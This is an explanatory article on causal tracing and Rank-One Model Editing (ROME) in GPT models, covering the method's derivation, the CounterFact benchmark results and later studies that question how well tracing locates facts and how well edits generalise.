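# ROME and causal tracing: locating and editing facts in GPT

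## How causal tracing looks for a fact inside GPT

Causal tracing and Rank-One Model Editing (ROME) are two methods for studying how a language model holds factual knowledge. Causal tracing identifies the internal states that carry a fact while the model processes a sentence. ROME changes the fact by making a small update to one of the model's weight matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau, Andonian and Belinkov, 2022) introduced both methods. Meng and colleagues concluded that in GPT models a fact about a subject corresponds to a computation in a fairly small region of the network, and causal tracing provided the first half of their evidence.

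### The network as a grid

A GPT model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, given the tokens so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token. After "The Space Needle is located in the city of", GPT reliably predicts "Seattle". Meng and colleagues write such a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, here (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). The prompt supplies s and r, and the experimenter measures the probability of o.

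The model is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same design, and its computation forms a grid with tokens along one side and layers along the other. At each crossing sits a hidden state, the vector that represents one token after one layer. It starts as an embedding, which combines a vector for the token with a vector for its position, and each layer then adds two things to it:

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

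Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the hidden state of token $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from the attention module, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m$ comes from the MLP module, the feed-forward part of the layer, which processes each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix, the down-projection matrix. (ROME edits that second matrix.)

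Each token in GPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. At the token "Needle", the network has access only to "The Space Needle", so whatever it computes there concerns the Space Needle in general, because the words asking about its location come later. The prediction comes from the last layer's state at the last token of the prompt. Somewhere in between, information about Seattle has to appear and reach that last token.

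### Three runs of one sentence

Every state in the grid depends on many others, so recording the activations alone does not show which ones matter. Meng and colleagues borrowed from causal mediation analysis, a statistical technique for measuring how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. They ran the model three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown".

In the clean run, the experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and saves every hidden state. In the corrupted run, the prompt is the same, but the experimenter adds random Gaussian noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens immediately after the embedding step. The noise has a standard deviation three times that of token embeddings in ordinary text. The words of the relation stay intact, so the input still indicates that the answer involves a downtown, but much of the information about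 the subject is lost and the probability of "Seattle" drops.

The third run, corrupted with restoration, uses the noisy subject again, but the experimenter replaces one hidden state, at one token and one layer, with the copy saved from the clean run. The later computation then proceeds normally. If the model predicts "Seattle" again, the restored state carried enough of the lost information to recover the answer. Repeating the run for every combination of token and layer gives a heat map.

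Two quantities summarise the result. The total effect is the damage that the noise does:

$$\mathrm{TE} = P_{\text{clean}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

The indirect effect of a state is the part of the probability that restoring this state brings back while the subject stays damaged:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(o)$$

Averaged over many prompts, these become the average total effect and the average indirect effect.

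### What the traces of GPT-2 XL showed

The main experiment tested GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, on 1,000 facts that it already produced correctly. To collect them, Meng and colleagues had the model complete template sentences and kept prompts for which the correct object appeared in the output before any other capitalised word. They repeated each corruption with ten samples of noise. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run, for an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

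Two regions of the grid stood out. One was the "late site", in the last layers at the last token of the prompt. Nobody should be surprised by it: the model reads its answer from the final state there, so restoring that state restores the answer completely. The other was the "early site", in the middle layers at the last token of the subject ("Needle"), well before the model has reached the question. Restoring a single hidden state there, at layer 15, gave an average indirect effect of 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. (The paper's appendix is a little out of step with this figure: it puts the average restored probability at the same spot at 15.0%, which would make the effect about 6.5 points.)

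Meng and colleagues then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt, where its effect peaked around layer 32.

A heat map of this kind is ambiguous. If restoring a clean state low in the network, at "Needle", brings "Seattle" back, the state may already contain the location, or it may only identify the Space Needle so that later layers can supply the location. To tell these apart, "Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restores hidden states while freezing the MLP outputs at that token to their values from the corrupted run, so the restored state can affect the answer only through paths that avoid those MLPs. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states higher up kept most of theirs.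 Freezing the attention modules instead produced no such transition. This suggests that the low states depend on the MLPs above them and the higher ones no longer do, which places the relevant computation in the middle layers. This is probably the strongest evidence in the tracing half of the paper because it bears on what the MLPs compute, whereas the plain heat map shows only where clean information is sufficient to restore the answer.

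From these results, Meng and colleagues hypothesised that each middle-layer MLP receives a vector encoding the subject and outputs memorised properties of that subject. They proposed that these outputs add up from layer to layer, and that attention in the high layers copies the sum to the last token of the prompt. The hypothesis places a fact in the middle-layer MLP modules as they process the subject's last token. They also conjectured, more boldly, that any fact could equally well be stored in any one of the middle MLP layers, based on a 2021 finding by Zhao and colleagues that transformer layers can be swapped with little change in behaviour.

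The conjecture goes well beyond the traces, which show where existing facts take effect but not where a new one could be stored. Tracing intervenes on activations, the temporary values of one pass through the network, and leaves the weights unchanged. The idea that the weights store facts is therefore an inference, which the researchers then tested by rewriting the weights of a single MLP layer.

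### How much depends on the procedure

Meng and colleagues got the figure of 6.6 points by restoring the MLP outputs of ten consecutive layers at once, because restoring a single layer's output generally had a negligible effect. They plotted each result at the centre of its window, and the peak came from the window centred on layer 17. They took the weak single-layer effects to mean that the decisive information accumulates across layers, which fits their hypothesis. But using ten-layer windows limits the resolution of the MLP trace to about a fifth of the network.

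Restoring layers in windows may also increase the measured effect. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored the MLP outputs of GPT-2 XL one layer at a time, summed the effects of neighbouring layers and compared the sums with the effects of restoring the same layers together. If each layer contributed independently, the two would agree. The joint peaks were 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the summed peaks for windows of three, five and ten layers, and the single-layer peak, at layer 15, was fairly weak. Zhang and Nanda suggest that a group of layers may perform a computation that none of them performs alone, which would be consistent with the hypothesis. Alternatively, the window may keep corrupted information from flowing back in between the restored layers, which would be a side effect of the procedure. They advise trying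 single layers first and interpreting any window result as a joint effect of the whole window.

The averages also hide exceptions, several of which Meng and colleagues printed. For a prompt about the maker of "Windows Media Player", the decisive token is "Windows", not the last word, "Player". For the location of Mitsubishi Electric, "Mitsubishi" matters and "Electric" does not. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, the model seems to rely mostly on "Madame". These exceptions make sense, since the informative part of a name need not come last, but they show that the finding about the last subject token holds only on average.

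Rewording the prompt can also shift the layer where the trace peaks. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in GPT-2 XL with three phrasings and got peaks at layers 16, 12 and 20. Two phrasings about the Space Needle peaked at layers 18 and 14. These are illustrations from a paper about a software tool, not a survey, and the peaks tended to fall in the same general region. Still, the differences are a reason not to identify a layer from a single trace. Benz and colleagues connect them with the finding by Peter Hase and colleagues that the traced layer is largely unrelated to the layer where edits work best.

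Meng and colleagues also varied the noise. When its standard deviation equaled that of the embeddings, a third of the usual amount, the total effect became so small that indirect effects were hard to make out. Uniform noise, and Gaussian noise matched to the actual mean and covariance of the embeddings, gave smaller effects than the standard noise, but still large enough to trace. When they also corrupted the token after the subject, the early site weakened somewhat but stayed at the last subject token, which suggests that this token doesn't stand out merely because it is the last one corrupted.

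Instead of adding noise, Zhang and Nanda swapped the subject for a comparable one, so that "The Eiffel Tower is in" became "The Colosseum is in", and tested which clean states restore "Paris". They used 145 pairs of prompts and restored windows of five MLP layers at the last subject token of GPT-2 XL. Noise produced a clear peak near layer 16, but with swapped subjects the peak was "not salient at all". Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects.

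Zhang and Nanda are concerned that noise gives the model inputs unlike anything in its training and partly breaks its internal machinery, so that restoration measures repair of that damage as well as recall of the fact. The direct evidence comes from a smaller model, GPT-2 small, on a different task, choosing which of two names completes a sentence. Certain attention heads normally direct most of their attention to the right name (0.58 on average). After replacement, these heads behaved as usual with the names exchanged, whereas after noise they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and do not claim that the noise results are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did.

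The two corruptions may also measure different things. Noise removes nearly everything about the Eiffel Tower, including that it is a landmark, while swapping in the Colosseum removes only what distinguishes the two landmarks. This would explain a smaller effect under replacement, but it would also mean that the noise trace mixes recall of the particular fact with recall of what kind of thing the subject is.

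The results also depend on the measure. Zhang and Nanda compared the probability of the correct answer with the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and the wrong one. Under noise, the summed MLP effects at the last subject token were 1.74 times those at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. Under replacement, the ratios were 4.33 and 1.22. So with the original noise and logit difference, the measure they recommend, the last subject token no longer has the larger effect. The evidence is stronger for the broad claim that MLPs do something important for recall while the model processes the subject than for the precise claim that their effect peaks at a particular layer and token.

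### The pattern in other networks

Meng and colleagues repeated the traces on two smaller GPT-2 models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters). All four models showed the early site with a large role for MLPs, though the peak layer varied. Attention in the first layers had a larger effect in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2.

Mamba is a harder test because it has no MLP modules or attention. It is a recurrent network that passes information along the text through an evolving state. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, traced 400 facts through its 2.8-billion-parameter version and again found both the early and late sites. They corrupted prompts by swapping subjects (Michael Jordan for Pelé), so noise cannot explain the result. No component of Mamba specialised in one site the way MLP outputs did in Pythia,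 a transformer of similar size that they ran for comparison, where those outputs had their effects at the early site and not the late one.

*How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) reports the early MLP site in two transformers, EuroLLM and mT5. In mT5, which has a separate encoder for reading its input, the site spans all the encoder's layers.

The main counter-example comes from *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025), which examined 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models followed the familiar pattern, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the largest effects at the last subject token were in early attention layers. Yet severing those layers hardly reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues concluded that severing does not suppress attention enough, so they zeroed each module's output over five consecutive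 layers, which again pointed to attention. That is a reasonable step, but the Qwen result then depends on which test one trusts. Their main Qwen model had 1.5 billion parameters. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026) found the early MLP site in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, with a secondary contribution from early attention.

Some newer models replace each MLP with many "experts", only a few of which process any given token. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) restored whole expert blocks at the final prompt position, so they studied the late site. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, one expert accounted for about half of the recovery at the best layer. In Mixtral, the expert they singled out had no special effect, and recovery depended on the pair of experts that had processed the token.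 Lu and colleagues state that such effects do not identify where knowledge is stored.

Park and Jo mainly studied masked diffusion models, which fill in blanks in a text over several steps and, unlike GPT, let each token draw on words to its right. They compared two of these, LLaDA and Dream, with ordinary models of matching size, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5, and found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the last subject token, though it was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models. Among facts that the paired models predicted with equal confidence, LLaDA's peak effect was 18 to 57% of LLaMA's. They also found that the same layers mattered when they switched off MLPs and when they measured how sensitive the answer is to MLP outputs.

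Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, looked more closely at LLaDA, replacing the subject with mask tokens instead of adding noise to it. Ten-layer windows gave two peaks at the subject, but the later one was an artefact of the windows adding up many small contributions. On a scale where 1 means full recovery, no single MLP layer exceeded about 0.03, while layers 0 to 8 together reached 0.936. The state in that early block also differs in content from its counterpart in GPT, because attention in the first layer mixes the wording of the relation into the subject's vector. GPT cannot do this when the relation comes after the subject. *TimeROME-DLM* (2026) reports results that differ further from those for GPT. It traced masked diffusion models across the successive filling-in steps and found recoverable facts at particular steps midway through, in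 the running hidden state rather than in a single early MLP.

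## How ROME rewrites one fact, and how the result was tested

If the weights of a middle MLP layer store the link between the Space Needle and Seattle, then the right change to those weights should link the landmark to another city. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME, which changes one down-projection matrix and is based on a particular view of how a matrix can store facts.

### A weight matrix as a memory

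The view is much older than transformers. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and James Anderson separately described how a matrix can act as an associative memory: multiply it by one vector, the key, and it returns another, the value. The simplest case has keys $k_i$ of length 1 that are all at right angles to one another. The matrix

$$W = \sum_i v_i k_i^T$$

then returns every value without error, because multiplying by $k_j$ cancels every term except $v_j$. The catch is capacity. In a space of $N$ dimensions only $N$ vectors can be mutually perpendicular. Kohonen's way round this was to allow overlapping keys and tolerate small errors, choosing the $W$ that minimises the total squared error $\sum_i \|v_i - Wk_i\|^2$.

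In an MLP module, the key is the vector that enters the down-projection matrix and the value is the vector that leaves it. These are different from the keys and values in attention. On this view, the key at a subject's last token identifies the subject, and the value carries its properties. Geva and colleagues described MLPs as key-value memories in 2021, but they treated each neuron as a separate memory, whereas ROME treats the whole vector as one key.

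Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, had used the same idea to edit image generators. In one demonstration, a user copied a rider's helmet onto a horse's head in one generated picture and marked a few other horses' heads. The edited model then drew hats on horses in new pictures. The edited layers contained nonlinear steps, so Bau and colleagues had to search for the update numerically. The down-projection in GPT is a plain matrix multiplication, so an exact formula gives the update.

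### Deriving the update

Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix $K$ and their values as the columns of $V$. The derivation assumes that the trained matrix $W$ is the least-squares solution for these pairs, which means that it satisfies

$$WKK^T = VK^T.$$

The edit should produce a new matrix $\hat{W}$ that maps the new key $k_*$ exactly to the new value $v_*$ and otherwise keeps the error on the old pairs as small as possible:

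$$\text{minimise } \|\hat{W}K - V\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{W}k_* = v_*.$$

Solving this with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising under a constraint, gives $\hat{W}KK^T = VK^T + \Lambda k_*^T$, where the vector $\Lambda$ holds the multipliers. Subtracting the equation for $W$ leaves $(\hat{W} - W)KK^T = \Lambda k_*^T$. With $C = KK^T$, this becomes

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^T.$$

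Inserting this into the constraint $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ fixes $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^T k_*}.$$

The numerator is the desired output minus the current one. The update is a column vector times a row vector, so its rows are all multiples of one vector and the matrix has rank one. This is why the method is called Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

The opening assumption that $W$ is a least-squares fit does little harm, even though GPT's weights weren't trained by least squares on a list of facts. If we define $V$ as whatever the layer now outputs for the keys in $K$, then $W$ fits perfectly. The formula gives the edit that changes those outputs least, so the choice of keys in $K$ matters.

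The matrix $C$ summarises which directions those keys commonly take and how strongly. To estimate it, Meng and colleagues ran randomly chosen Wikipedia articles through the model and collected 100,000 key vectors from all kinds of tokens, not only names. Multiplying $C$ by a constant doesn't change the update, so a sample is enough, and the same estimate can be reused for every later edit to that layer.

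A small example shows what $C$ does. Let $W$ be the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let $C = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$, so keys along the first axis have four times the weight of keys along the second. The edited matrix should map $k_* = (1, 1)$ to $v_* = (1, 3)$.

- The current output is $(1, 1)$, so the gap is $(0, 2)$.
- $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, and its product with $k_*$ is $1.25$.
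- $\Lambda = (0, 2)/1.25 = (0, 1.6)$.
- The update therefore adds $1.6 \times (0.25, 1) = (0.4, 1.6)$ to the second row of $W$ and nothing to the first.

The new second row is $(0.4, 2.6)$, and $k_*$ now returns $(1, 3)$ as required. The common key $(1, 0)$ used to return $(1, 0)$ and now returns $(1, 0.4)$, a shift of 0.4. Without $C$, the update would add $(1, 1)$ to the second row and shift the common key by 1. The rare key $(0, 1)$ shifts more with $C$, by 1.6 instead of 1. Weighting each squared shift by how common its key is gives a total of 3.2 with $C$ and 5 without it.

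By the same algebra, the edit shifts the output for any other key $k$ by $\Lambda$ times the number $k_*^T C^{-1} k$. Every affected output therefore moves along the same direction, by an amount that depends on how much $k$ resembles $k_*$ once common directions are discounted. Subjects whose keys resemble the edited subject's are most at risk of unintended changes.

### From a sentence to a key and a value

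The formula needs the vectors $k_*$ and $v_*$, but the user supplies words. In the published code, *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)*, a request consists of a prompt with a gap ("{} plays the sport of"), a subject ("LeBron James") and a new object ("football"). ROME then works in three steps. For GPT-2 XL, all three involve layer 18, which is near the centre of the layers where the traces show the MLP effect.

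ROME computes the key by running the model on short texts that end with the subject and averaging the vectors that enter the down-projection matrix at the subject's last token. It averages them because the vector varies with the words before the subject, and the edit should work in any context. Meng and colleagues describe 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, generated by the model, but their implementation appendix gives 20 prefixes of 5 or 10 tokens. The exact number seems unimportant, since 60 prefixes gave the same overall score as 20, though using none lowered the score from 89.2 to 86.1.

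According to *Rebuilding ROME* (2024), the original code also departed from the derivation. It used both the averaged key and the key from the bare prompt in the update equation, so $k_*$ was no longer guaranteed to return $v_*$. A corrected version, r-ROME, uses only the averaged key. Its edits generalised better but had slightly lower efficacy, and it avoids one cause of collapse under repeated editing.

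**Choosing the value.** No formula gives the vector that means "plays football", so ROME searches for it by gradient descent. It replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector $z$, leaves all weights alone, and adjusts $z$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} -\log P_z[o^* \mid x_j + p] \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_z[\,\cdot \mid p'] \,\big\|\, P[\,\cdot \mid p']\big).$$

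Here $P_z$ is the model's prediction with $z$ in place, $p$ is the prompt and the $x_j$ are the random prefixes. The first term falls as the new object $o^*$ becomes more likely. The second is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. For the prompt $p'$, "{subject} is a", it compares the predictions with $z$ in place to those of the unedited model, so that LeBron James remains a person while his sport changes. The search takes at most 20 steps, and the final $z$ becomes $v_*$.

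The penalty sometimes fails. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL generated text describing the game as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues call this essence drift and saw less of it in the larger GPT-J.

To insert the pair, ROME computes $\Lambda$ and adds the rank-one matrix to the weights. The edit takes about two seconds on one GPU for GPT-2 XL. Guo and colleagues' 2026 editor for diffusion language models uses the same averaged key and $C^{-1}$ direction, but estimates $C$ from randomly masked text.

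A rank-one edit leaves a trace in the weights. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), Youssef, Zhao and colleagues trained models to recover the inserted object from the edited matrix, without the prompt, with up to 99% accuracy. They also reversed edits by removing the matrix's largest singular components, the rank-one pieces that contribute most to it. This restored the original answer for up to 94% of ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, but only about 80% in Llama 3 and 63% in Qwen2.5.

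### What CounterFact measures

Meng and colleagues first tested ROME on zsRE, an existing set of questions and answers. The model produced the edited fact correctly 99.8% of the time after ROME and 99.6% after fine-tuning, so this test barely separated the two. The test for side effects was also weak. It used random facts, and every method scored between 23% and 25%, close to the unedited model's score.

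They therefore built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 records that each specify a false fact to write into the model. One record moves the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. Peter Hase and colleagues had pointed out in 2021 that editing benchmarks often used targets to which the model already gave a high probability, which makes editing look easier than it is. A false target usually has a low probability before the edit, and the model is unlikely to have learned it in training, so a success is probably due to the edit.

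To test the edit, each record includes two paraphrase prompts that word the same fact differently ("Gazi University is headquartered in"). It also includes ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects for which the old object is correct, such as other organisations based in Ankara. The model's answers to these should not change, which is a demanding test because the subjects' keys are likely to lie close to the edited one. Further prompts call for free text that depends on the fact indirectly, for example about the restaurants around the university's headquarters.

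An edit passes on efficacy if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one after the original prompt, and on generalization if the same holds after a paraphrase. A neighbourhood prompt passes on specificity if the old object is still more likely than the new one. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three pass rates, so a method that does badly on any of them gets a low score.

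This rule is lenient. If the edited model gives Glasgow a probability of 2%, Ankara 1% and Istanbul 40%, the edit counts as a success. A neighbour whose correct answer falls from 60% to 2% also passes, as long as Glasgow stays below 2%. *HiEdit* (2026) and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still define their CounterFact scores this way.

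### The results of 2022

The main comparison used 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. Fine-tuning trained the down-projection weights of one layer on the new statement, and constrained fine-tuning also limited how much each weight could change. In MEND, a separately trained network predicts the weight change.

| Model and method | Score | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
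| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 30.5 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.1 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 66.9 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 57.9 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 89.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
| GPT-J, unedited | 23.6 | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 68.7 | 99.6 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| MEND | 63.2 | 97.4 | 53.6 | 53.9 |
| ROME | 91.5 | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

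Almost every method in the table could make the model repeat the new statement, but only ROME also did well on both paraphrases and neighbours. Fine-tuning carried over to paraphrases but also gave most neighbours the new object. Constrained fine-tuning spared most neighbours but had little effect beyond the original wording. ROME's neighbourhood score was less than three points below the unedited model's 78.1.

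The lenient rule does not explain ROME's success on the edited fact itself. On GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that the new object's probability exceeded the original object's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the original prompt and 62.7 on paraphrases. For neighbouring subjects, the correct object led by an average of only 5.0 points before any edit and 4.2 after ROME, so the specificity score depends on small differences between two mostly unlikely words.

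In free text, ROME's edits sometimes also changed what the model wrote about related facts. After an edit that placed Liberty Island in Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it credited him with inventing the first vaccine. The Curie edit didn't change the field it gave for another physicist, Robert Millikan, which was astronomy both before and after the edit, though that was wrong.

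Fifteen volunteers also compared passages generated after 50 different edits, each made with both ROME and constrained fine-tuning. They were 1.8 times more likely to rate ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact, but 1.3 times less likely to rate it as more fluent. The automatic measure of fluency, which mainly detects repetition, did not show this loss, scoring the two methods almost equally (621.9 and 621.4).

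### Side effects that CounterFact misses

CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts never mention the edited subject, so they miss side effects that appear only when the subject is mentioned. In *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. Once the text had mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The researchers call such edits "loud facts".

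Their benchmark, CounterFact+, puts the edited statement before each neighbourhood prompt. With GPT-2 XL, this lowered ROME's pass rate from 76% to 14%. Editing doesn't explain the whole drop, because the unedited model also fell, from 78% to 52%, probably because models tend to repeat text from the prompt. But ROME was still 38 points below the unedited model, compared with about two points on the original test. Constrained fine-tuning scored 38% on the new test, well above ROME's 14%.

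Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the edited and unedited models' predictions. Both models read the same prompt, which avoids the repetition problem. On GPT-2 XL, putting the edited statement first raised the divergence about twentyfold for ROME and by about a third for constrained fine-tuning. This may be because the search for $v_*$ rewards any vector that makes "Rome" likely after the edit prompt, and the only other prompt it checks is "The Louvre is a". It doesn't penalize a vector that also makes "Rome" likely in whatever text follows.

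Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise the scoring rule itself in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* They inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts into Llama 3 with MEMIT, ROME's successor, and varied the strength of the term that protects other knowledge by a factor of 10,000. The neighbourhood pass rate stayed between 87 and 90%, close to the unedited model's 89%, but the share of prompts on which the edited and unedited models agreed about the most likely next token fell from 95% to 74%. A different top token is not necessarily an error, since the model may only have started its answer differently. But a specificity score that moves by under three points while a quarter of the top predictions change cannot support a claim that an edit left everything else alone. The experiment used large batches of edits rather than single ROME edits, so the result counts against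 the measure more than against ROME.

In *Beyond Local Edits*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) add noise to the embeddings of the edit prompt, instead of using fixed test sentences, and compare the model's final hidden states before and after editing. In GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit, a later method in the same family as ROME, lowered CounterFact specificity from 78.7 to 70.1, but the hidden states on the noisy prompts before and after editing had an average similarity of only 67.7 out of 100. Some of these prompts still contain the edited subject, where the edit is meant to cause a change, so the figure overstates the unwanted drift.

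### Natural questions and free answers

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested whether edited models answer questions correctly. Their benchmark, QAEdit, has 19,249 questions from three standard question-answering datasets, such as "To whom was Grete Stern married?" Each edit inserts the correct answer to a question the model had got wrong. The model then answers in its own words, and another language model grades the answer. On Llama-2-7b-chat, six editing methods averaged 38.5% correct, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. ROME, in its corrected r-ROME form, reached 58.5%, slightly below a form of fine-tuning at 61.1%. On Llama 3, ROME reached 69.1% and fine-tuning 56.0%.

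The average slightly understates ROME's performance because it includes two methods that scored only 1.2% and 21.6%. Even on CounterFact itself, ROME's success on the original prompt in Llama-2 fell from 99.6% to 83.6% when Yang and colleagues switched to free answers, so the questions are not the main problem.

They traced the loss to particular evaluation habits. One is teacher forcing, in which the tester gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer before checking each next word, so that an early mistake cannot affect later words. Another is cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer. In Llama 3, on a sample of QAEdit questions, removing teacher forcing lowered ROME's score only from 98.5% to 96.7%, or from 93.0% to 85.1% when the prompt also contained instructions. Letting the model decide where to stop lowered the score far more, from 95.4% to 47.8% without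 instructions and from 78.3% to 55.6% with them. Edited models often gave the right answer but spoiled it by continuing. One repeated "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" over and over, and another answered "April 1st" and then added a false statement.

These habits belong mostly to later editing research. Meng and colleagues calculated the 2022 CounterFact scores by comparing probabilities and examined free text separately. Whether a correct name followed by nonsense counts as a failed edit also depends on the purpose. It is a failure if the goal is a usable model, but the name is the relevant part when testing whether the weights now link Röntgen to the first Nobel Prize in physics.

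Results on paraphrases challenge the original claim more directly. When Yang and colleagues scored CounterFact paraphrases by how many words of the answer the model got right, ROME scored 42 to 47% on Llama-2, Mistral and Llama 3, compared with 96.4% in 2022. The two tests used different models and different measures, and ROME's 62.7-point lead on GPT-2 XL suggests that its edits carried over to new wordings there. On the newer models, they carried over less than half the time. This is consistent with Guo and colleagues' view that such edits work for near-copies of the prompt but not reliably for paraphrases.

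## Does a successful edit show where the fact was stored?

Meng and colleagues offered ROME's success as evidence for their account of where GPT stores facts. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. If restoring a hidden state brings back the correct answer, that state carries the fact.
2. The weights that produce the state store the fact.
3. An edit works best in the weights that store the fact.
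4. A successful edit at the traced location therefore confirms that the model stored the fact there.

The conclusion needs a stronger assumption than step 3, namely that edits in the wrong place fail or at least do clearly worse. If an edit worked best in the right place but almost as well everywhere else, one success would be weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

Tracing a fact to a hidden state also leaves it uncertain which weights store the fact, because no single matrix produces that state. Freezing the MLPs during tracing pointed to the middle layers, but it could not distinguish a matrix that supplies "Seattle" from one that converts information already present into a form later layers can use.

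### Edits at every layer and token

To check that location matters, Meng and colleagues applied ROME at each combination of layer and token position in GPT-2 XL. Edits worked best at the last subject token, where both generalisation and specificity peaked in the middle layers. Generalisation was highest at layer 18, next to the centre of the MLP peak in the causal traces. Edits at earlier or later tokens generalised poorly, spilled over to other subjects, or both. When they edited attention modules in the late layers, the model merely repeated the new statement. They concluded that they understood where and how GPT stores factual associations.

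The agreement about layers is between two averages. Suppose traces peak at very different layers for different facts, but layer 18 is the best place to edit all of them. The averages could still match, even though the trace of a particular fact wouldn't help us choose where to edit it.

### The comparison fact by fact

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, made the comparison one fact at a time. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, completes correctly. ROME and MEMIT edit this model successfully at layers 4 to 9, yet many of the traces peaked elsewhere, for example at layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. (The width of the restored window accounts for some of this spread, since it shifts peaks near either end of the network.)

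For each fact, they restored MLP outputs in windows of five layers and recorded how much of the lost probability came back. They then edited the same fact at nine different layers and calculated a rewrite score, which is the rise in the new object's probability as a share of the largest possible rise:

$$\frac{P_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - P_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

Facts with stronger traces at layer 6 were not easier to edit at that layer, although they should have been if edits work best where the model stores a fact. The correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

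Perhaps inserting a false fact is the wrong task to compare with tracing. Hase and colleagues therefore tried four other editing problems, some closer to what tracing does, and four editors: ROME, MEMIT, and constrained fine-tuning of either one layer or five layers. Their example prompt is that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Spain.

| Editing problem | Aim of the edit | Most that tracing added to explained variance |
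|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Make a false answer ("Sweden") likely | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Make the model give the answer it gave when noise hid the subject | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" unlikely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Make "Spain" likely even when noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

Fact forcing has little practical use, but it has the same noisy input and the same goal as causal tracing. Even for fact forcing, always choosing an early-to-middle layer would work better than using the traces to choose one. The result for erasure is perhaps more surprising, because knowing where a fact is stored should help most when the aim is to remove it.

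### How much the ceiling matters

Choice of layer explains 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, but most of that is probably the gap between the last layer and all the others. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, so causal tracing had few failures to predict. The regression errors in the paper imply that edits at the last layer failed almost completely. They failed because no attention follows the last MLP, so a change to the subject's vector there cannot reach the token from which the model predicts its answer.

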